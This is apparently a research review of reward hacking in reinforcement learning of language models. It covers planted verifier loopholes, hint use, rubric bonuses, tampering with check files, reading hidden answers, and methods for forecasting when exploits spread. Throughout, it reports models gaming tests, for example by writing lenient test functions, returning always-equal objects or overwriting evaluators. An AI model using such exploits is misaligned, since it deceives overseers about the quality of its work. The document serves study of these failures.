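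Training did not noticeably increase the share of false positives. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and in the largest group of persistent errors all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't converged on one exploit. The model received these rewards from the first steps, so the obstacle can't have been a failure to discover them. A better explanation is that each gap in the tests rewards particular wrong programs for one task, so there is no single behaviour, like writing "python", that is rewarded on every task. An accepted wrong program also gets no more reward than a right one, so training does little to favour it.

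Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, showed similar correlations of 0.70 and 0.81. In preregistered runs of 800 steps, neither showed a rising share of false positives, but the test on the smaller model would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

The 0.20-point gap is less reassuring than it looks because training improved accuracy on the new tasks by only about two points in either version. The upper bound of 0.75 points therefore allows for a loss of roughly a third of the gain. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a perfect verifier improved accuracy by more than 60 points, which made a plateau much easier to detect.

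The extra tests are imperfect too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model and found that only 47.57% were definitely wrong programs, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests or time limits. An earlier version of the checking rules gave 68.84%, so the figure depends a good deal on the rules used. Even at 47.57%, the verifier often rewarded wrong programs, yet training did not make them more common.

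### The pattern across 58 studies

Other natural errors resemble the planted ones more closely. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted stock openings, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Both exploits work on almost any question, unlike a gap in the tests for a single programming task.

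Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error's structure decides which outcome occurs, while its rate decides how costly the outcome is. They sort the results into three groups:

| Type of error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | 40% of questions reversed, a loss of about 4 points |
| Systematic, and the model can learn to trigger it | Plateau or collapse | "python", from 85.6% to 0.6% |
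| Systematic, and the model can't turn it into reward | Gradual or limited loss | Leaky MBPP tests, 0.20 points |

The division between rate and pattern holds up fairly well, but it is too simple. Random errors can cause large losses: one study in the review found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty. Changing only how often "python" was accepted also changed the result from collapse to near-ideal training, so the rate can determine the outcome as well as the size of the loss. Average accuracy has some predictive value too. In another study in the review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

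The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. Several central results rest on a single run or a single pairing of model and judge. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of effects, not their size, because the studies' models and training budgets differ too much.

A more basic difficulty is that their definition of an exploitable error is circular in practice. They call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, but for most of the studies, the main evidence of this is what happened in training. For example, they count the leaky tests as an error that the model couldn't exploit largely because the tests' false positives did not increase. This way of sorting errors is bound to make the exploitable ones look more harmful. Egashira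 and colleagues' experiment with phrases avoids the circularity because they measured each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage in the untrained model.

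## Whether a harder or longer exploit is prevented or only delayed

Egashira and colleagues tested phrases only three tokens long, so a model could produce any of them easily. Other exploits are harder because they require a calculation, a search through files or an answer in a strict format. The extra difficulty might stop a learner from ever using the exploit, or it might only delay the learner.

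To study whether making an exploit harder or longer prevents it or only delays it, researchers have trained models on rewards with planted loopholes and given finished models the chance to use one. Only training can show whether an exploit appears late or never, because a finished model no longer changes. Tests of finished models are still useful for comparing how the difficulty of the exploit and the difficulty of the honest task affect exploitation. Models exploit loopholes less often when the exploit is longer and more often when the honest task is longer.

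### Harder hints slow the learner down

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems with a hint in each prompt. In the easiest version, the hint was the answer. In three harder versions, the model had to calculate the answer from the hint in one, two or three steps. For example, if the answer was 12, the hint could be 3 × 3 + 3.

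With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. It learned more slowly with each extra step of arithmetic, but the reward ended close to 1.0 in all four versions. Wang, Joshi and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that a model exploits a loophole when doing so is easier than solving the task.

The experiment doesn't test the limits of that hypothesis, because three steps of arithmetic are still much easier than a hard mathematics problem. A hint that took as much work as the problem itself would be a better test. The hint also appeared in every prompt, but this may not have been essential, since a 3-billion-parameter model also learned to use direct hints when only about a quarter of the problems had them.

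The harder hints did make the exploit easier to detect, because the model had to write out the arithmetic. A second language model that read this reasoning could often tell that the first was using the hint, but it largely failed to do so when the hint was direct.

### Finding an exploit and spreading it

The hints varied only in how much work they took to use. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why exploitation may be slow. Discoverability is how soon the learner begins to exploit an error, and exploitability is how fast the exploit then spreads.

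Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained against a language-model judge that scored answers using a written list of criteria (a rubric). Answers received a bonus of 0.5 if they had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The score without the bonus stood in for the true reward. Each of four features was tested on two sets of tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight runs.

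Onset was the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind wishes | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
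| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |
| Kind wishes | Instructions | None during training | Not reported |
| Fixed format | Health | None during training | Not reported |

The odds ratio is the odds of the feature among good answers during the first 60 steps, divided by its odds among bad answers. Good answers are those that scored above 0.5 without the bonus, and bad answers are the rest. For example, if 10% of the bad answers contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of the good ones did.

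Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature with a high odds ratio spreads because training reinforces the good answers that contain it. The conditional advantage of Egashira and colleagues is based on a similar idea. Within each set of tasks, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. If the order were random, the chance of this in both sets would be 1 in 36.

The ratio works less well for comparing different tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both new bonuses, the rewarded words on health questions had a lower ratio than the fixed format on instructions, yet the model began to exploit them in less than half as many steps. This contradicts their claim that features with lower ratios consistently took longer to discover. How often the model produced each feature at the start may also have mattered, and they suggest that two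 of the eight runs showed no exploitation because the features were rare.

A larger bonus shortened the delay before the exploit began, but less than proportionally. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the words on health questions, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format on instructions.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether some features were harder to produce by asking the untrained model for each one directly. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the words, 98.67% for kind wishes, 95% for self-praise and 66% for the format. The format also spread much more slowly once the model had begun to exploit it. Its prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, whereas the rewarded words on health questions went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

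The distinction is useful because an exploit can be easy to carry out and still hard to find. On instruction tasks, the model could produce kind wishes almost every time on request, but it never learned to exploit them during training. The evidence on slow spread is thinner, because only the format run showed it. The measurements also don't fully separate slow spread from difficulty of discovery. The format reached 20% prevalence by step 171, but its onset came only at step 301, so slow spread made it look harder to discover than it was.

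### The same exploits in different models

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard it can be to get a model to exploit planted errors at all. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Some were trivial, while others were fairly difficult for the best open coding models of the time. Each problem included a hint from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

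EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the errors very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty checks and a secure check grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. This gap overstated the exploitation because it included honest attempts with bugs that the faulty checks missed.

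EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

Both models faced the same exploits and could find about equally many when asked, so neither the difficulty of the exploits nor the models' ability explains the gap. EleutherAI speculates that the weaker tendency to exploit also explains why the Qwen models learned so slowly from reinforcement learning, but it didn't report a comparable run with GPT-OSS that could confirm this. Qwen models don't always learn exploits slowly, since an earlier one learned to use direct hints in a few steps.

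In follow-up work, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some types of exploit and measured how often it used other types as training went on. Four of the other types appeared later than the rest and were generally more complicated, though the pattern was not entirely clear.

| Checkpoint | All tested types | The four late types |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.45% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
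| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

The late types were about a tenth as common as average at checkpoint 25 but nearly as common as average by checkpoint 76. This shows that a type of exploit with no successes in thousands of attempts can become common with more training. The model learned from examples rather than from reward, so the result doesn't show how long it would have taken to discover the exploits by itself.

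EleutherAI also looked for words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the model's reasoning before each exploit. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning before 62.5% of the exploits had no such words, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. EleutherAI describes the earliest exploits as looking accidental. If they were accidental, complicated exploits may appear later partly because a model is less likely to produce one by accident.

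### What a few examples can change

In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to build a target number from given numbers, but it can also earn the reward by tampering with the files that define or check the problem. Only two of eight models learned to tamper without first seeing examples of exploits, but most of the others learned to after seeing a few.

Those examples came from ordinary training data, a set of 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of them, or roughly 190, were exploits. After fine-tuning on these solutions and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the error in over 96% of their final test answers. When the researchers removed the exploits from the data and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, even though the exploit was equally difficult.

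Even after seeing the examples, Llama3.1-8B had an exploit rate near zero, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether too few examples explained these low rates, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. All three began exploiting earlier when the share of exploits was higher. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% with every share, so having fewer examples only delayed exploitation. Qwen2.5-3B ended at about 19% with the lowest share and 45% to 52% with the other two, so for that model the share also affected the final rate.

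Llama3.2-3B reached 80% after seeing 100 exploits among 2,000 solutions, but stayed below 20% after seeing nearly twice as many among 15,599, so the number of exploits in the data can't explain these results. The higher share of exploits in the smaller set may have made exploiting more likely, or the far larger number of honest solutions in the larger set may have made it easier to solve the tasks honestly. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

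### Hidden answers and finished models

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied how hard an exploit was for models that had finished training. The models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, and had access to files that included the answer. At level 0, the prompt gave the answer's location. At level 1, the model had to look through a folder to find it, and at higher levels the answer was in deeper folders with more irrelevant files. At level 5, it was also encrypted.

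Each of five models had 30 runs at every level, and exploitation became less common as the difficulty rose. Two of the models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, read the answer in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level, even though the first increase in difficulty only required listing the files in a folder. This seems to be because they did not discover the answer, rather than because reaching it took too much effort. It is debatable whether level 0 involves an exploit, because the prompt tells the model where to find the answer.

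A model that never read hidden answers in this test may still read them elsewhere. With 30 runs, the true rate at any one level could still be almost 10%. In a broader test with 11 games at level 2, Qwen3.6-plus read hidden answers in 12% of its runs of three games. It also took half of its opportunities to exploit planted bugs.

Roth and colleagues found a kind of delay even without training. They had three models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before first reading the hidden answer, but after that they almost always read it again. A single-game test would therefore have underestimated how often these models use the exploit in longer sessions.

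### When the honest task takes longer

Roth and colleagues also made the honest task harder while leaving the exploits in place. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, shuffled a sliding puzzle more thoroughly and added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks without putting a larger one on a smaller one. For most models and games, exploitation became more common with each increase in difficulty.

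In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves an exploit saves can grow quickly as disks are added. The shortest honest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. One of the planted bugs let the model place larger disks on smaller ones. With that bug, the shortest solutions take only 5 and 13 moves (calculated from the rules), so it saves 2 moves in the easiest version and 114 in the hardest.

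*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on practical tasks such as cleaning data and analysing logs. The harder version of each task had more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but the available exploits stayed the same. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the harder one. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from an average of 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, but neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

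The earlier calculation for a 20-step exploit also helps show why the lengths of the exploit and the honest task both matter. The table applies it to an exploit of 3 or 10 steps and an honest task of 12 or 23 steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | 3-step exploit | 10-step exploit | 12-step honest task | 23-step honest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 89% | 79% |

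At 90% reliability, lengthening the exploit from 3 steps to 10 removes most of its advantage over the 12-step task. If the honest task then grows to 23 steps, the longer exploit is again about four times as likely to succeed. At 99% reliability, the differences are much smaller. The difficulty of an exploit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the honest task is for the same model. (A real model may not choose between them by their chances of success, and a finished one may have learned to avoid exploits altogether.)

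Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with each task using the results of the previous one. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. Longer chains give a model more opportunities to exploit a task, but this alone would produce a gradual rise. For example, a model that exploited 2% of tasks would exploit at least one in 13% of seven-task chains. Thaman attributes the sharp rise at five to the fifth task being the first one graded on data that the model can't see, which prevents the model from checking its own work.

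That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a jump is weak. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so there were 65 chains of length five. The exploit rate on those was 8.1%, or about five chains.

Differences in training mattered more than the extra work. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6% on the standard tasks and 3.9% on the harder ones, while R1-Zero's was already 13.9% on the standard tasks.

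Thaman also made the exploits harder to use, for example by checking outputs more strictly and limiting access to files. This reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Some of these measures removed an exploit completely, so the drop reflects changes in whether exploits could be reached as well as in how hard they were.

### When a delay becomes permanent

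Whether training only delays a difficult exploit depends partly on what happens to the honest task in the meantime. The earlier calculation with two outputs can show this if one output is the exploit and the other is an honest attempt. While the exploit's probability *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at the rate 2*g*, where *g* is the exploit's average reward minus that of an honest attempt.

Suppose the exploit always earns 1 and honest attempts initially earn 0.2 on average, so *g* is 0.8. If honest attempts never improve, halving the exploit's initial probability from 0.002 to 0.001 only doubles the wait, as before, from about *t* = 310 to about *t* = 625.

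Now suppose that honest attempts improve during training and the difference shrinks as *g*(*t*) = 0.8 exp(−*t*/500). The total fall in 1/*p* can then never exceed 2 × 0.8 × 500 = 800. For the exploit that starts at 0.002, 1/*p* starts at 500, so the exploit still takes off, at about *t* = 490. For the one that starts at 0.001, it starts at 1,000 and can't fall below 200, which means that the exploit's probability never exceeds 0.5%. The same halving of the initial probability now prevents the exploit. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores any effect of other outputs on the exploit.)

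A model may therefore never learn a difficult exploit if it learns the honest task first. This may be why six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* improved at the task instead of exploiting the error, since a correct solution there earns as much as an exploit. *Countdown-Code* did not test this explanation. The explanation would also fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that planted exploits took over on hard problems but not on easy ones.

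In the rubric experiment, by contrast, the model receives the bonus on top of the score for the answer, so adding the feature earns another 0.5 however good the answers become. Because that incentive remains, longer training might well have led to exploitation in the two runs that showed none. Wang, Hao and colleagues expect this too, but they didn't extend those runs.

Even when the incentive lasts, a delay can be enough if training ends before the exploit's onset. Of the eight runs, two had reached onset by step 100, four by step 400 and six by step 500. But a designer can rely on such a delay only for the same model and the same amount of training. A different model, a few exploits in the fine-tuning data or a harder set of problems could each make onset earlier. The guarantee that Shang and colleagues proved for rare errors also weakens as training continues.

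A late exploit can also do as much harm as an early one. Self-praise appeared latest on both sets of tasks and led to the lowest scores on separate tests of the same skills. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a self-praise bonus. On instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

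## Whether exploitation can be forecast before training

The same exploit can take over within a few training steps, after hundreds of steps or never, depending on the model, its earlier training and how hard the task is to do honestly. Some researchers conclude that exploitation depends on training dynamics, meaning how the policy changes from step to step, and that the reward error alone can't determine whether it happens. If so, a forecast would also need information about the learner and the training plan. Several groups attempted such forecasts in 2026.

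### A bonus for one word

The claim that reward hacking is "a dynamics problem" comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's own account of experiments with its training tools. Nearly all of them used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 100 training steps. The reward was

(1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score,

where the visible score measured the writing task in the prompt, and the hidden score was 1 if the answer contained a secret word and 0 otherwise. Nobody told the model about the word.

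In the first experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

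Rarer words took longer, but by much less than the take-off formula for two outputs implies. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about four times as long. This may be because the formula assumes plain gradient steps, while the optimisers used for language models rescale small gradients.

For exploits much rarer than 0.16%, the table doesn't support Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. Even taken together, the patterns that Lyu and colleagues looked for in their untrained model were about fourteen times rarer than that, and none took over in 300 steps. The lowest rates in the table are also very uncertain. They appear to come from a sample of 640 stories, since all six percentages match whole numbers out of 640. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, and the true rate for "Tuesday" could be anywhere from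 0.004% to 0.9%.

### When the intended task is too easy or too hard

In the next experiment the secret word was "silver", and the model wrote about the benefits of exercise. The prompt set requirements such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. Prime Intellect kept the prompt the same and changed only how the visible score counted these requirements.

| Visible score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half of the answers had "silver" |
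|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all requirements are met | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any requirement is met | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Exploitation came soonest when the visible score gave the model nothing to learn from, because it was out of reach or already perfect. If the training method divides rewards by their standard deviation, that could explain the timing. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and one answer in a group of 16 contains the word. If all 16 have the same visible score, that answer's normalised advantage is 3.75. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantage falls to about 1.1, because most of the spread comes from the visible task.

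Moderate difficulty delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it in any of the five conditions. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The exploits that Lyu and colleagues planted never took over on easy problems, but they earned no more reward than a right answer. The secret word, like the bonus in the rubric experiment, added reward even when the visible score was perfect, so the result for easy tasks does not necessarily conflict with theirs.

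Two attempts to discourage the exploit backfired. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", which appears in "silver", and the model exploited the bonus more, apparently because the ban made the visible score harder to improve. When the company told the model not to write about metals, the exploit took off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a model with 3 billion parameters. The company suggests that mentioning metals made related words more likely.

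Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of take-off. This must happen because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is greatest when half of the answers earn it. The peak confirms that an exploit is spreading but gives no early warning.

### Forecasts recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded forecasts before ten further runs. They used exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start. From their earlier runs they had fitted a rule for onset, which works out to

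onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03.

The pattern with the highest exposure took over first in nine of the ten runs, and in all nine its onset fell within the forecast's 90% window. But the windows were wide. For an exposure of 3.33, the forecast was step 82 with a window from 44 to 153, and onset came at step 60. In the six runs with only two planted patterns, onset always came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the rule may not carry over well to other starting policies.

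The other four runs simulated a repair by using a fixed rule to reject one of the patterns. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, but this delayed the first exploit by only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other because another pattern took its place. The forecast failed in one of the four runs because the judge accepted the predicted pattern hardly more often than the model's ordinary answers.

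### How SimHack simulates a training run

Exposure describes only the start of training. *SimHack* forecasts the whole course of exploitation by simulating it. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits.

The models wrote programs for about a thousand LeetCode problems, and the reward had one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own lenient version and pass. In the second, a program passes if it works on the examples in the prompt, so the model can write a program that stores the answers to those examples. The data cover 325 training runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe is a starting model, an order of problems and a set of training settings. All but 20 of the runs had the first loophole.

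The simulator contains no language model. For every problem it stores the probabilities that an answer is correct, an exploit or neither, estimated from the untrained model's answers. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take the problems that the recipe schedules next.
2. For each problem, draw as many imaginary answers as the recipe calls for, using the current probabilities.
3. Normalise each answer's reward within its problem, as GRPO does.
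4. Use the normalised rewards to update the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the batch.

The update works on logarithms. The initial state of a problem is log(*p*_correct/*p*_other) and log(*p*_exploit/*p*_other), and training adds an offset Δ to each, which starts at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ ← Δ + ρ(*a*Δ + *b*),

where ρ follows the learning rate. The term with *a* strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and *b* adds new ones. Both depend on the sampled answers. Each problem has one set of fitted numbers for how strongly its answers affect other problems, and another for how strongly it responds to them. An exploit that earns reward on one problem can therefore raise the exploit rate on a problem where it has never occurred.

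Correct answers and exploits can both become more common at first, before further growth in exploits reduces the share of correct answers. Suppose that 20% of the answers to a problem are correct, 1% are exploits and 79% are neither. Take the ratio of correct answers to answers that are neither, and the ratio of exploits to answers that are neither. If training adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the first ratio and 3 to that of the second (both offsets are invented), the shares become 35% correct and 13% exploits. If the second offset then grows to 5, exploits rise to 53% and correct answers fall to 19%.

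The researchers choose the numbers that make the behaviour in a few real runs, called reference runs, most probable. They then keep the numbers fixed and simulate a new recipe 100 times to get a range of onset times.

### How accurate the simulation was

In the main test, the researchers used ten reference runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe, to forecast the results of eight recipes for Qwen3-4B, a model about seven times larger. They compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. As an alternative forecast, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

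| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early-onset estimate | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The last row concerns the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. This figure matters most to someone choosing a safe training length, and the simulator had almost no advantage on it.

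The error of 23.5% mainly reflects how much runs with the same recipe differ. Splitting ten runs into halves makes the alternative look worse than it is, because when chance puts one half above the average of all ten, the other half falls below it. A forecast that matched that average exactly would still have an error of about half the difference between the halves, or roughly 12%. (This is exact for means but only approximate for the medians used here.) So an error of 11.3% is about as low as any forecast could achieve in this test, but it doesn't show that the simulation is more informative than real training in general.

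One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had an error of zero for both methods. *SimHack* counts a run that never reaches onset as reaching it at the final step, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

An onset also doesn't always mean that the true reward has fallen. For the first loophole, *SimHack* counts a program as an exploit if it comes with a function that undermines the tests, even when the program itself is correct.

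The ten reference runs take about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model takes about 49, so the simulator saves compute after a few comparisons. But the initial state comes from 1,024 answers to each problem, or about a million in total, while an average run of the larger model produces about 50,000 at the standard 256 answers per step. Generating answers uses less compute than training on them, but *SimHack* doesn't report how much it used to generate these.

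### Initial frequency, problem order and number of answers

In *SimHack*'s data, a policy with a higher exploit rate before training could reach onset later than one with a lower rate. This doesn't contradict Prime Intellect's table, in which only the word changed and the model and recipe stayed the same. An exploit's initial frequency seems to predict well whether it will spread before other exploits in the same run, but it is a poor guide to which of two models or recipes will reach onset first.

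The order of the problems made a large difference. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. *SimHack* suggests that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when the model has already found the exploit and produces few correct answers to compete with it.

The researchers also designed new orders by hand, simulated them and tried the four most promising in real training. Exploitation began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy without exploits before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across these eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79. It is unclear how much the simulator contributed, because the researchers had designed the new orders to delay exploitation and did not try the ones that did worse in simulation in real training.

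Sampling more answers per problem made exploitation start at an earlier step, as the discovery view predicts. But going from 16 to 64 answers per problem also quadruples the number of answers in each step, so exploitation may not have started after fewer answers in total.

### Forecasting a known exploit

All these forecasts concern exploits that someone already knew about. To fit *SimHack*, the researchers need reference runs in which the exploit spread, a detector that recognises it, and the same set of problems as in the planned run. They had to refit the simulator on new reference runs for the second loophole. If the untrained model never produces the exploit on some problem, *SimHack* replaces the zero frequency with a small positive number. For an exploit absent from all the samples, the forecast would depend on that arbitrary number. The method can therefore predict when a known exploit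 will spread, but not whether a model will find an unknown error.

One alternative is to examine the verifier instead of looking for particular exploits. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program depends on only ten features, such as the user's role, so they could calculate exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly. They built faulty verifiers and tested each one on prepared explanations before training. These tests measured selection error, which is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error.

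| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training (0.73 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the features that mattered | 0 | 0.87 |
| Almost the same, but it confuses similar features | 0.03 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Mentioning the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Naming enough features to determine the decision | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Only the right decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

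In the third and fourth rows, the models learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. Both verifiers scored explanations too high on average, as the test had shown before training. The verifier in the last row had by far the largest selection error but caused no padding. Every answer already contained the right decision, so the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps.

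The error alone predicted a good deal, including which verifiers would lead to padding. But Arunkumar and colleagues also needed a short trial run to see how often the model's rewards were all equal, a frequency that depends on the learner. In all ten replication runs, the verifier in the fourth row lowered the true reward compared with exact rewards, and the difference was clear in seven. The size of the loss did not replicate, and five preregistered attempts to explain it failed. The test also requires explanations whose true quality is known, which few designers have.

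### Warning signs in models that still look clean

A forecast early in training may still be useful if one before training isn't possible. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that a model has learned how an exploit works before it uses the exploit often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests. The model could pass the tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning an object that compares as equal to everything.

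At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked three questions about each: whether the program solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass the test without solving the task. Two other language models rated each reply from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of exploits for which all three replies were rated at least 4.

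The three abilities emerged in the same order as the questions, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The probe score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained exploitation began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define sustained exploitation as an exploit rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row. They also grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained exploitation began and measured the exploit rate 20 steps later.

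| Exploit rate now | Low probe score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Exploit rate alone would have ranked two of the models in the wrong order. One already exploited the tests 15% to 30% of the time but had a low probe score. The other rarely exploited them but had a high score, and it went on to exploit them more than the first.

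This is promising, but the probe score rises throughout training, so among checkpoints with few exploits, those with high scores probably come later in the run and are closer to onset. Beigi and colleagues do not compare the probe with a forecast based only on the training step, so it's hard to say how much the questions add. They also chose the threshold of 0.35 after seeing the results, although they say that nearby thresholds give the same order.

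The score measures whether the model can recognise exploits, not whether it uses them. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a correct reward at about step 180, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the faulty reward, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar pattern in a model that could overwrite its evaluator. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded. A falling exploit rate is therefore weak evidence that the model won't exploit the reward again.

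EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of exploits while they were still too rare to count. It started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, recorded how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how improbable that text was. For the earliest model, this method estimated a rate of three in a billion, but the measured rate was about three in ten thousand. The method missed most early exploits, apparently because they happened by accident.

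The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over the first three checkpoints correctly separated all 16 cases into types of exploit that later became common and types that did not, while the trend over only the first two led to some mistakes. EleutherAI warns that this test was too easy, because most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The models also learned from examples instead of reward.

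### Larger models and independent tests

No one seems to have independently replicated *SimHack* or the probe score yet. The forecasting experiments also used fairly small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters at Prime Intellect, 1.5 billion in Lyu and colleagues' runs and at most 4 billion for *SimHack*. Beigi and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with an exploit rate of 8% and a probe score of 0.10, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 48% and 0.62. If exploitation becomes common only above a certain model size, reference runs on a smaller model would contain too few exploits to fit a simulator.

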